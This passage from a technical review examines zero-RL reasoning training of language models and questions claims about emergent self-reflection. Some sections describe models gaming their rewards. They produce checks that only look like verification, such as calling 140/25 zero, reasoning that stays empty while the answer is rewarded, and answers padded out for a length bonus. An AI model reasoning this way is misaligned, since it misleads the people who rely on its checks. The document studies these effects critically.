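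The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends on how the base model is prompted. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five tests with three prompts. The model averaged 0.0 with R1-Zero's template, 26.5 with SimpleRL's template and 38.2 with no template. The trained SimpleRL model averaged 46.6, a gain of 20.1 points over the base model with SimpleRL's template and 8.4 points over the base model with no template. Reinforcement learning here partly made up for the drop in score that the template had caused.

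Zeng and colleagues also reported that self-reflection emerged after a few training steps. Answers first became shorter because training soon suppressed the base model's tendency to mix program code into its solutions. They then grew steadily. The report gives the base model's accuracy but not the number of self-reflections in its answers.

### STILL-3-Zero-32B: keywords from the first step

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 90,000 problems, after removing those that a 7-billion-parameter model always failed or nearly always solved. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% for the base model to 37.08% and was still climbing when they reported it.

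Chen, Min and colleagues tracked three groups of keywords in the model's AIME answers throughout the run: verification ("verify", "double check", "confirm"), reflection ("however", "reflect", "wait") and correction ("correct", "revise", "adjust"). The keyword ratio was already about 0.1 at step 0 and rose during training. They concluded that the base model could already perform the individual actions, and that reinforcement learning taught it to combine them into a deliberate process.

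The ratio is probably a share of answers, since words like "verify" and "however" can hardly make up a tenth of all words. Its rise is open to the same doubts as R1-Zero's word counts, because answers grew longer and some of the keywords are ordinary mathematical vocabulary. The model may also have taken some of its reflective vocabulary from the prompt, if the 32-billion-parameter run used the detailed instructions that Chen, Min and colleagues recommend. Those instructions ask the model to verify its steps and suggest phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

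The effect of the prompt depended on model size. Qwen2.5-1.5B became more accurate with a short prompt like R1-Zero's than with the detailed one, perhaps because it had trouble following the longer instructions. Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate with both, but wrote shorter answers with the detailed prompt.

### VisualThinker: questions about pictures

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, applied the recipe to Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter base model that takes images as well as text. The training questions asked about the position, depth and number of objects in synthetic scenes. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for the right format. On CV-Bench, which uses existing image collections, accuracy rose from 31.4% to 59.5%.

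Much of that rise probably came from the model learning to give an answer at all. On depth questions, which ask which of two objects is closer, the base model scored 0.16%, while random guessing would score 50%. Zhou and colleagues mention that it tended to write HTML code. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data brought the model to 57.8%, less than two points below reinforcement learning.

Answers became shorter as the HTML disappeared, then grew longer, and the model began to write sentences such as "But wait! I can think of something else." Zhou and colleagues called this the first multimodal aha moment from a base model of this size, but they did not report how often Qwen2-VL-2B wrote such sentences before training. It may already have written some, since *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found similar expressions in the newer and larger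 Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any GRPO. Of two models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one used these expressions about twice as often as the original model and the other hardly more often.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.0%, higher than the base model ever reached, but its reasoning became empty. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer, it wrote that it would measure the distance from the camera to each object, then just answered "box". Accuracy still rose when the researchers froze the language part of the network and trained only the rest, so that gain cannot have come from a change in how the language part reasons.

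To get longer reasoning out of the instruction-tuned model, they added 0.001 points for every token. An answer at the 700-token limit of their main run would earn a bonus of 0.7, compared with 1 point for being correct. Answers grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. In one answer, the model kept listing positions that a giraffe did not occupy relative to a person until it reached the limit. Chen, Min and colleagues also tried a length bonus, on models they had already fine-tuned. More answers were cut off at the length limit, and accuracy fell. Their bonus for reflective words, capped at 20 per answer, lengthened answers without reducing accuracy.

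A later version of the image study, *VisualThinker*, adds a small amount of cold-start data (example solutions to imitate before reinforcement learning) and reaches 70.6% on CV-Bench, 11 points higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

### The reply: reflection at epoch 0

In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (February 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for the aha moment in models that had received no reinforcement learning. They sampled answers to 500 MATH problems from Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models. For each model they used either R1-Zero's template or SimpleRL's, whichever it followed better. Neither template asks for reflection. They drew eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is), for a total of 40,000 answers per model.

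Every model except Llama wrote phrases such as "recheck", "try again" or "let's think again", and the Qwen2.5 models did so most often. Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because it often appears without any reflection. They also gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B the problem that the SimpleRL report had used to illustrate its aha moment, and the model corrected itself. In their follow-up, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, they found that even Llama models used one such phrase, "think again".

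Reflection can be present in a model without being frequent. Liu and colleagues counted the problems on which reflection appeared, and the model had many chances to reflect on each one. *From Emergence to Control* counted answers instead and found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers to MATH problems. At that rate, about 5% of problems would show it at least once in eight tries. Reinforcement learning therefore had an existing behaviour to amplify in these models, but that behaviour was still rare.

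Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the reflections improved the answers. They found four patterns in the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the model confirms a correct answer, corrects a wrong one, changes a correct one to a wrong one, or keeps reflecting without reaching a usable answer. They call the last two superficial self-reflection. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in responses whose final answer was wrong.

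That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because this model solves only 33% of MATH-500 with the same template. About two thirds of all its answers are wrong, so even a phrase with no influence on correctness would turn up mostly in wrong answers. Harder problems may also lead to both more reflection and more wrong answers. Finding out whether reflection changes the answer requires a different kind of test, which later studies attempted.

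Their explanation of growing length is more convincing because they observed the change during training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with GRPO and *TinyZero*'s reward. Until step 88, the model mostly learned to earn the 0.1 points for format, which required finishing before the length limit and putting the answer in its tags. Long, rambling wrong answers disappeared, and the average length fell sharply. After step 88, the model began trying for the full point by making more attempts per answer, and length rose again. The length changed suddenly because the reward had two levels and the model learned to earn the easier one first.

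On mathematics, response length and reflection were less closely linked. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH problems, response length fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases did not follow the same pattern.

Their follow-up identifies another cause of longer answers, one unrelated to reasoning. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's training signal by the answer's length. If two answers are equally wrong and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000, each token of the longer answer is penalised a tenth as much. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this division and the division by the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy held up.

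### What survives of the early claims

The models still gain accuracy, although some gains are smaller than they first looked. SimpleRL's gain shrinks with a better prompt, and part of VisualThinker's comes from learning to give readable answers, but neither gain disappears. SimpleRL-Zoo's results, described earlier, also suggest this.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that reinforcement learning created the behaviour. TinyZero, SimpleRL and VisualThinker gave no count of it for the untrained model, and when Chen, Min and colleagues and Liu and colleagues checked untrained models, they found reflection. Liu and colleagues largely accept that training amplified the behaviour, saying that it turns superficial self-reflection into the effective kind. More attempts and more checks on Countdown are what Pan and colleagues meant by search and self-verification. Pan's and Liu's groups therefore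 disagree more about where the behaviour began than about what training did to it.

Reinforcement learning does not always amplify existing reasoning behaviours. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that the words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" became more frequent when the model trained on a single problem and slightly less frequent when it trained on 1,200.

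The broadest recent test, *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 zero-RL runs from base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. One of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from Qwen2.5-32B and went from 10.8% to 91.4% (the base model does badly with that run's template), yet used "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. Related openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not take its place. In the remaining run, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters began to correct itself with "Wait", although its base had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. Kou, Hou and colleagues, who ran the test, suspect that the habit was latent in its pretraining. These counts provide little evidence about silent or differently worded checks, but they show that large gains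 at these sizes do not require R1-Zero's characteristic vocabulary.

### Is the Countdown threshold about size?

The difference between the 0.5 and 3 billion parameter models in *TinyZero* could reflect a minimum size for reasoning or, equally, a minimum success rate below which a model earns too few rewards to learn from.

At each step, a player combines two of the remaining numbers, which can give up to six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). Three numbers therefore allow 108 sequences of steps, four allow 3,888, and six allow about 21 million. Five of the 108 sequences make 936 from 467, 55 and 524, so a random choice would succeed 4.6% of the time. For making 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, 39 of the 3,888 sequences work, or 1.0%. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) sampled five answers per puzzle on *TinyZero*'s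 data. With five random guesses, at least one would be correct 21% of the time on the first puzzle and 5% of the time on the second.

Ten attempts within a single answer would raise the random player's success rate to 38% and 10%, which is a strong incentive to search. But searching only helps a player who can tell when an attempt has succeeded. A model that mistakes 504 for 406 gains little from being able to try again, because it accepts its first attempt. Small models may well fail at Countdown because their arithmetic is unreliable, and they might learn to search on puzzles with sums they can do.

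Studies of models of fixed size support the same conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar, Gui and colleagues, 2025) graded Countdown puzzles by how many numbers they contain and trained models on easy puzzles before gradually moving to hard ones. The models learned to solve puzzles they had failed at first, and beat the base models even when both had many tries. Gandhi and colleagues found that two 3-billion-parameter base models, from Qwen and Llama, diverged sharply under *TinyZero*'s training. *Stream of Search (SoS)*, an earlier study by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), pretrained models from scratch on Countdown. Models trained on complete searches, including mistakes, were 25% more accurate than those trained only on the best route to the answer.

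A model with half a billion parameters can also play the game well. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Report*, a model of that size solved 68% of its test puzzles on the first try, 14.5 points more than the 7-billion-parameter teacher from which it had partly learned. Like DeepSeek-AI's distilled models, it had examples to imitate, so its success does not contradict *TinyZero*'s failure with zero RL. It suggests that the small base model failed there because of what it sampled. One could test this directly by training the 0.5-billion-parameter base model on two- and three-number puzzles until it succeeded as often as the 3-billion-parameter model did at the start, and then checking whether it began to search.

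## One recipe across many sizes: SimpleRL-Zoo and the Qwen2.5 scaling study

*TinyZero* could not show whether its smallest model failed because it was small or because it solved too few puzzles to learn from. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues reduced the risk of too few correct answers by giving weaker models easier problems, and ran zero RL on ten base models with the same reward. Most earlier replications of R1-Zero had used Qwen models, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* also included models from outside that family. According to *OctoThinker*, R1-Zero's training seemed hard to replicate on other popular base models such as Llama.

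### Ten base models and one reward

Five of the models are general Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a sixth is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The others are Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues trained each one with GRPO on about 8,000 problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. Each step used 1,024 questions with eight rollouts per question. Every token counted equally in the loss, so long wrong answers were not penalized less per token than short ones.

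The easy set combined GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with level 1 of the five levels in MATH. The medium set covered MATH levels 1 to 4, and the hard set covered levels 3 to 5. The simple prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning, while the longer one also asked for the final answer in a box. The scores below are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Problems | Prompt | Before | After | Gain |
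|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Medium | Simple | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Hard | Simple | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | Longer | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hard | Longer | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hard | Longer | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard | Longer | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Easy | Simple | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
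| Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Simple | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Easy | Longer | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 24B | Hard | Longer | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |

Accuracy rose in all ten models. Among the five general Qwen models, the one with 1.5 billion parameters gained the most percentage points and the one with 0.5 billion the fewest, with no steady trend among the other three. The percentage reduction in errors, however, generally rose with size, from 10% at 0.5 billion parameters to 22% at 1.5 billion, 25% at 7 billion, 24% at 14 billion and 30% at 32 billion.

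The choice of test matters even more. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, the smallest Qwen model went from 0.3% to 0.7%, the 7-billion-parameter one from 0.3% to 15.6%, and the largest from 4.5% to 27.2%. Llama stayed at 0.2% on AIME, but its GSM8K score rose from 39.7% to 79.2%. Anyone who looked only at AIME, as DeepSeek-AI did when it dismissed its own 7-billion-parameter model, would miss that improvement. GSM8K also accounts for about two thirds of Mistral 7B's average gain.

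Zeng and colleagues also measured pass@k for Mistral 24B. After training, the model was more likely to solve a problem in one try than the base model was in eight. On the AIME and AMC competitions, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead at every *k* up to 128. They take this as strong evidence that training did more than reorder existing answers. It is better evidence than accuracy alone, but it comes from one model, and a base model that often fails to produce a usable solution has a low pass@k for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

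Answers grew longer in all nine models other than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens. Longer answers were not always a good sign, because Mistral 7B often hit the length limit while writing gibberish in several languages. For most of the other models, fewer than 5% of answers hit the limit.

### Which behaviours changed

Throughout training, GPT-4o labelled the reasoning behaviours in the models' solutions to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The two smallest Qwen models mainly took up subgoal setting. The share of their answers with this behaviour rose four- to fivefold, and verification and enumeration also became more common. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter models showed these behaviours often from the start, and their rates hardly changed.

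Outside the Qwen family, enumeration and verification rose about three- to fourfold in Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Mistral 24B. In Mistral 24B, verification and backtracking went from nearly 0% to about 50% of answers. Mistral 7B showed few reasoning behaviours at any point.

One published pair of solutions shows the change in Mistral 24B. The problem gives *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + 3*x*² + 1 and asks for numbers *a* ≠ 0 and *b* such that

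$$f(x)-f(a)=(x-a)^2(x-b).$$

The base model answers (−1, −1), which is wrong. The trained model tries *b* = 0, checks it and finds that it violates one of the conditions. It then writes "Let's try another possibility" and arrives at the correct pair, (−2, 1).

A check by the smallest Qwen model is much less convincing. The problem asks for the sum of the roots of 1/*x* + 5*x*² = 6*x* − 24, which is the same as 5*x*³ − 6*x*² + 24*x* + 1 = 0. The trained model tests whether *x* = 1/5 is a root, gets 140/25, and writes that this equals 0. It then divides the polynomial by *x* − 1/5 and adds up the supposed roots. Its answer, 6/5, is correct only because this method gives the right sum even when the number used is not a root. Zeng and colleagues present the solution as an example of verification, and an outcome reward would reinforce it. The label identifies text that has the form of a check,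 but doesn't measure whether the model could tell a right result from a wrong one.

The near-zero starting levels also need careful interpretation, because the longer prompt uses the Qwen chat layout, which was probably rare in the pretraining data of a Mistral base model. One published answer by the untrained Mistral 24B breaks off right after the words "Step-by-step solution", so it contains no solution to verify. Part of the rise to 50% may therefore come from the model learning to write solutions at all, although that cannot explain why half of the finished solutions include a check.

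Keyword counts would have missed much of the change. In DeepSeek-Math, the share of answers with words such as "recheck", "wait" and "alternatively" stayed low throughout training, while GPT-4o found more and more reasoning behaviours. When Zeng and colleagues read the solutions, they found checks that used none of the listed words, such as recalculating an intermediate result, though one of their examples does contain "try again", which is on the list. The near absence of "wait" in other small models therefore may not mean that they rarely check their work. But GPT-4o may also have counted ordinary calculation steps as checks.

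### Why change and final level give opposite pictures

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises the share of answers containing a check from 10% to 45% in a small model and from 85% to 90% in a large one. The small model gains 35 points and the large one only 5, which suggests that reinforcement learning affects small models more. But after training the large model checks twice as often, so comparing only the finished models suggests that checking increases with model size.

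Both descriptions are accurate. The change measures what this training added, while the final level also includes what the model learned in pretraining. A behaviour that starts at 85% can rise by at most 15 points, so it can't grow fourfold. Log-odds have no such ceiling, and the small model still changes more on that scale, by 2.0 compared with 0.5 for the large one.

The general Qwen models resemble this example, with large changes in the smallest models and high levels in the largest. The Mistral models show the opposite pattern, as the 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed and the 24-billion-parameter model changed more than any other in the study. Size could explain this, but the larger Mistral model is also more than a year newer and was trained on harder problems with a different prompt.

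The same difficulty affects the Qwen comparison. Zeng and colleagues matched the prompt and the problems to each model because weak models became unstable with the longer prompt and learned nothing from problems they could not solve. They also set the KL penalty ten times higher for models above 14 billion parameters. As a result, only two of the five general Qwen models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained under identical conditions, and they gained almost the same number of points. The small Qwen models, which took up subgoal setting, also had a different prompt from the larger ones, which already used it.

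### A penalty for bad format

Comparisons within a single model avoid these problems. In one such experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the reward, giving −1 to any answer that did not follow the required format, such as putting the final result in a box. Four invented rollouts for one question show the effect on GRPO's advantages:

| Rollout | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Reward with format penalty | Advantage |
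|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, boxed | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Correct, not boxed | 1 | +1.00 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, boxed | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, not boxed | 0 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the penalty, training discourages a correct solution and encourages a wrong one. Without the first rollout, the boxed wrong answer would be the only one of the remaining three with a positive advantage (+1.41). This will often happen with a model that seldom uses boxes.

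Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's answers quickly became longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which followed the format from the beginning, did well at first but later lost accuracy and wrote much shorter solutions. One possible reason is that the penalty makes long attempts riskier, because an answer cut off at the length limit has no box and scores −1 instead of 0.

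The result shows that a weaker model can fail under a reward that at first causes a stronger one little trouble, because the stronger model rarely triggers the penalty. It does not show that every format reward is harmful, since this reward is harsher than R1-Zero's, under which a correct answer without the tags earned as much as a wrong one with them. A later experiment at 104 billion parameters also bears on this question.

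### Problems that are too hard or too easy

Zeng and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of the three problem sets. Mistral did worse when trained on harder problems, and on the hard set its answers grew longer with no gain in accuracy. Qwen, by contrast, did better with harder problems, and on the easy set its answers became shorter.

The share of informative groups, those with both right and wrong answers, explains much of this. Before training, Mistral 7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K and 4.2% of MATH-500. If the model were equally likely to solve every question in a benchmark, 85% of its groups of eight answers would be informative on GSM8K, but only 29% on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B solved 88.2% and 64.6%, which gives 63% on GSM8K and 97% on MATH-500. The real shares would be lower because success rates vary across questions. Still, the same 8,000 problems can be nearly useless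 for one model and close to ideal for another of the same size.

Two smaller experiments are consistent with this. Mistral 24B was about six points more accurate after 100 steps with 32 rollouts per question than with eight. With one or four rollouts, its training was unstable and could collapse. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained better at sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 than at 0.6 and 0.8, which make sampling less random. More rollouts and more varied ones both improve the chance of finding a correct answer, though other effects may contribute to these results.

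### Imitation before reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues also tested the older practice of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using Mistral 24B and about 15,000 short solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The fine-tuned models started with higher accuracy but finished with lower accuracy than the model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Even 100 steps of fine-tuning lowered the peak levels of enumeration, verification and backtracking. With 500 steps of fine-tuning, enumeration and verification fell markedly in the later stages of reinforcement learning.

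They repeated the experiment with OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of instructions and answers. Each score is the highest average across the six mathematics tests reached within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Imitation steps before RL | Best average during RL |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 44.6 |
| 200 | 38.9 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 |

Twenty steps at 512 examples per step, or about 10,000 examples, lowered the model's score by five points. After 4,000 steps, accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 87.7% on GSM8K but from 45.0% to 21.6% on AMC. The drop was therefore greatest on problems where a first attempt often fails. Longer reinforcement learning might have closed some of the gap.

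DeepSeek-AI's distilled models also learned by imitation, and they did very well. The difference probably lies in the examples. DeepSeek-R1's long solutions include checks and changes of approach. Short solutions go straight to the answer, so a model that imitates them learns to leave those steps out. The Mistral 24B runs all used the same model size and the same reward for correct answers. Fine-tuning changed only what the model tended to write before reinforcement learning began, and this reduced how much checking emerged.

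### Identical settings from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

To isolate the effect of model size, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used the same problems and settings for seven sizes of Qwen2.5, training both the base and instruction-tuned versions. They used GRPO, a reward of 1 or 0, and more than 50,000 mathematics problems in order of increasing difficulty. They ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

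The researchers call the share of wrong answers the test loss, *L*. They found that it falls along a nearly straight line when both loss and resources are on logarithmic scales:

$$\log L(N,X)=-k(N)\,\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, and *X* is either the amount of training data or the amount of computation. *E*(*N*) sets the height of the line for each model. The slope *k*(*N*), which measures how efficiently a model learns, rises with model size but never exceeds *K*_max. It reaches half of *K*_max when *N* equals *N*₀.

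One of Tan and colleagues' fits for base models and training data gives *K*_max = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 11.5 billion parameters. The third column below, calculated from these values, shows how much the number of errors falls when the data increases tenfold. The last column gives the trained models' accuracy on the 500 test problems, from their comparison with other companies' models.

| Parameters | Slope *k* | Fall in errors with ten times the data | Accuracy after training |
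|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.006 | 1% | 7.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.016 | 4% | 11.6% |
| 3 billion | 0.028 | 6% | 18.2% |
| 7 billion | 0.051 | 11% | 33.8% |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 16% | 45.0% |
| 32 billion | 0.099 | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 0.116 | 24% | 60.7% |

The accuracies implied by another table in the study, which includes the spread between repeated runs, are one to six points lower, but the sizes rank in the same order. The smallest model barely improves with additional data, while the largest makes nearly a quarter fewer errors. The advantage of size also levels off. The slope increases by 45% from 7 to 14 billion parameters, but by only 17% from 32 to 72 billion. When the models had the same amount of computation instead of the same data, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the largest one at first, because each of its training steps requires less computation.

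The formula fits the measurements closely (*R*² above 0.99), and the slopes of the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the slope of the 72-billion-parameter one well. The slope describes how fast accuracy improves, but not its starting level. The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely. Tan and colleagues observe that the full learning curves look more like an S, with slow progress at both ends, and offer a second formula for that shape.

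They obtained the same form of curve with instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They infer from this that the optimisation process governs the scaling, rather than properties specific to the base model's architecture. The fitted values support a weaker conclusion, that the two families share a type of curve but do not get the same benefit from training. In the corresponding fits for data, *K*_max is 0.091 for Llama and 0.133 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models, so Llama's efficiency levels off about a third lower.

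Using identical problems also has a drawback. The smallest model still solved only 7.0% of the test problems after training. At that rate, at most 44% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 98% for the largest model. Small models may therefore appear inefficient in the formula partly because the problems were too hard for them. Zeng and colleagues reduced this effect by choosing easier problems for weak models, but their models then trained on different data. A researcher can hold the problems fixed or try to hold the success rate fixed, but not both, because models of different sizes solve the same problems at different rates.

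Tan and colleagues also tested repeating a smaller set of problems instead of using new ones. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but 100 led to overfitting. This makes the small data sets in SimpleRL-Zoo look less limiting, since 100 steps of training go through its 8,000 problems only about 13 times.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero: a bare reward and much more data

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They collected about 129,000 problems in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, leaving out multiple-choice questions and proofs because a program cannot score them reliably. Each training step used 128 questions with 64 rollouts per question. They used no KL penalty or separate format reward, but the checker looked for the answer only between two tags, so a correct answer outside the tags scored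 0, the same as a wrong one. The penalty in SimpleRL-Zoo would have scored it below a wrong answer in the right format. Before training, the base models already followed the format often enough to learn it quickly.

The algorithm was PPO. With the settings that Hu and colleagues chose, the advantage of the token at position *t* reduces to

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

before normalisation, where *R* is the reward of the finished answer and *V*(*s*_t) is the reward that PPO's second network predicts just before that token. Unlike in GRPO, tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. StepFun's *Open Reasoner Zero*, a project page by the company behind the work, reports that PPO penalised repetitive text more strongly than GRPO did. That could matter for small models, since DeepSeek-AI's had tended to repeat themselves. On the other hand, Zeng and colleagues found little difference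 between the two algorithms when they tried both on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The 32-billion-parameter model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, slightly above the 47.0% of DeepSeek-AI's zero-RL model from the same base. Hu and colleagues emphasise that they needed only a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 16 times as many answers (8,192 compared with 512). Their 1,200 steps therefore produced about 9.8 million answers, roughly twice the 5.1 million from DeepSeek-AI's 10,000 steps.

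Because SimpleRL-Zoo used the same four base models, the results on MATH-500 give a rough idea of what the larger collection of problems added:

| Qwen2.5 base model | Untrained | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.8 | 34.4 | 31.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| 7 billion | 64.6 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| 32 billion | 68.6 | 82.4 | 92.2 |

At the two smallest sizes, training on 8,000 problems worked at least as well as training on 129,000. At 32 billion parameters, the run with more data scored almost ten points higher, which matches Tan and colleagues' finding that large models benefit more from additional data. However, the two projects also differed in algorithm, prompt and amount of training. Open-Reasoner-Zero also gave only its 32-billion-parameter model a final stage of 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had rarely solved.

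Hu and colleagues looked for reflection by counting answers that contained "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" or "however". Correct answers with one of these words were longer than the average answer throughout training. They interpret this as the model using more thinking time to reach correct answers, but the pattern would appear even if the words had no effect, because longer answers are more likely to contain one. For example, if every 100 tokens had a 5% chance of containing a listed word, 23% of 500-token answers would contain one, compared with 64% of 2,000-token answers.

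Around step 680, reward and length both began to rise faster, and Hu and colleagues saw more pronounced reflection in later answers. They did not publish a comparison of reflection across the four model sizes. The finished 32-billion-parameter model hardly ever writes "wait".

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

All ten models in SimpleRL-Zoo improved their average score on tests of general knowledge, science and instruction following, although they had trained only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, rose from 62.7 to 82.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

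Most of that rise probably did not come from new knowledge or better reasoning. Hu and colleagues report an MMLU score of 83.3 for the same base model before reinforcement learning and 84.9 after, so with suitable prompting the base model could evidently answer most of the questions already. Mistral 24B's rise from 31.7 to 78.8 in SimpleRL-Zoo may have the same explanation, since its starting score was close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options. Hu and colleagues found a more impressive gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, where the score rose from 55.1 to 74.4, above the 69.2 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model.

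The smaller models in Open-Reasoner-Zero show little sign of such transfer. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 12.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 16.8%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer beyond mathematics at any model size. Accuracy improved on other mathematics tests but barely changed in programming and science. On logic puzzles, some of the larger models got worse, especially those with 14 billion parameters. The researchers used a separate prompt for each subject, which may have left less room for easy gains from learning how to present an answer.

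### Higher accuracy at every size, different behaviours

SimpleRL-Zoo supports scale invariance in the weak sense that rewarding correct answers raises accuracy in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, provided that the problems suit the model. Hu and colleagues also report gains at all four of their sizes, and in the published version they add that the recipe works on other model families without changes to the algorithm. Tan and colleagues extend the range to 72 billion parameters, but their results contradict the stronger claim that the same training brings the same improvement at every size, because their small models learned far less from the same problems.

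Neither of the two later studies shows whether the same behaviours emerge at every size, because Tan and colleagues did not count behaviours and Hu and colleagues did not compare their keyword counts between models. SimpleRL-Zoo did compare behaviours between models and found different changes in different models, which is evidence against scale invariance in this second sense.

It is less clear that size caused the differences. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral 24B are similar in size and trained with the same reward, prompt, problem set and KL penalty. Verification and backtracking rose from almost none of Mistral's answers to about half, while Qwen's behaviour hardly changed. The two models differed mainly in what they had learned before reinforcement learning began.

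## Same reward, different pretraining

Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral 24B differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which part of their earlier training mattered. Several research groups have therefore varied the earlier training while keeping the reward and model size fixed. Some altered an existing model before reinforcement learning, and others pretrained their own models on text whose contents they knew.

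### Two models with 3 billion parameters

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, using *TinyZero*'s code. Both runs used PPO for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle. The two models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout the run. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B already showed all four behaviours considerably more often on Countdown than Llama-3.2-3B, and also more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has 23 times as many parameters. For this game, Qwen's pretraining increased the initial frequency of these behaviours more than Llama's much larger size did.

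Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked. It still had to recognise the right total, so it was checking in some sense, but a labeller that looks for explicit checks would record a decline in checking.

### Showing Llama the behaviours first

To test whether the starting behaviours caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours. They briefly fine-tuned the models on these solutions, a step they call priming, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Priming means the training is no longer zero RL, but it changes the models' starting point while keeping the reward the same.

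| What Llama-3.2-3B imitated first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Solutions with an empty chain of thought | About 30–35% |
| Placeholder text as long as real solutions | About 30–35% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains, up to or above Qwen's level of about 60% |
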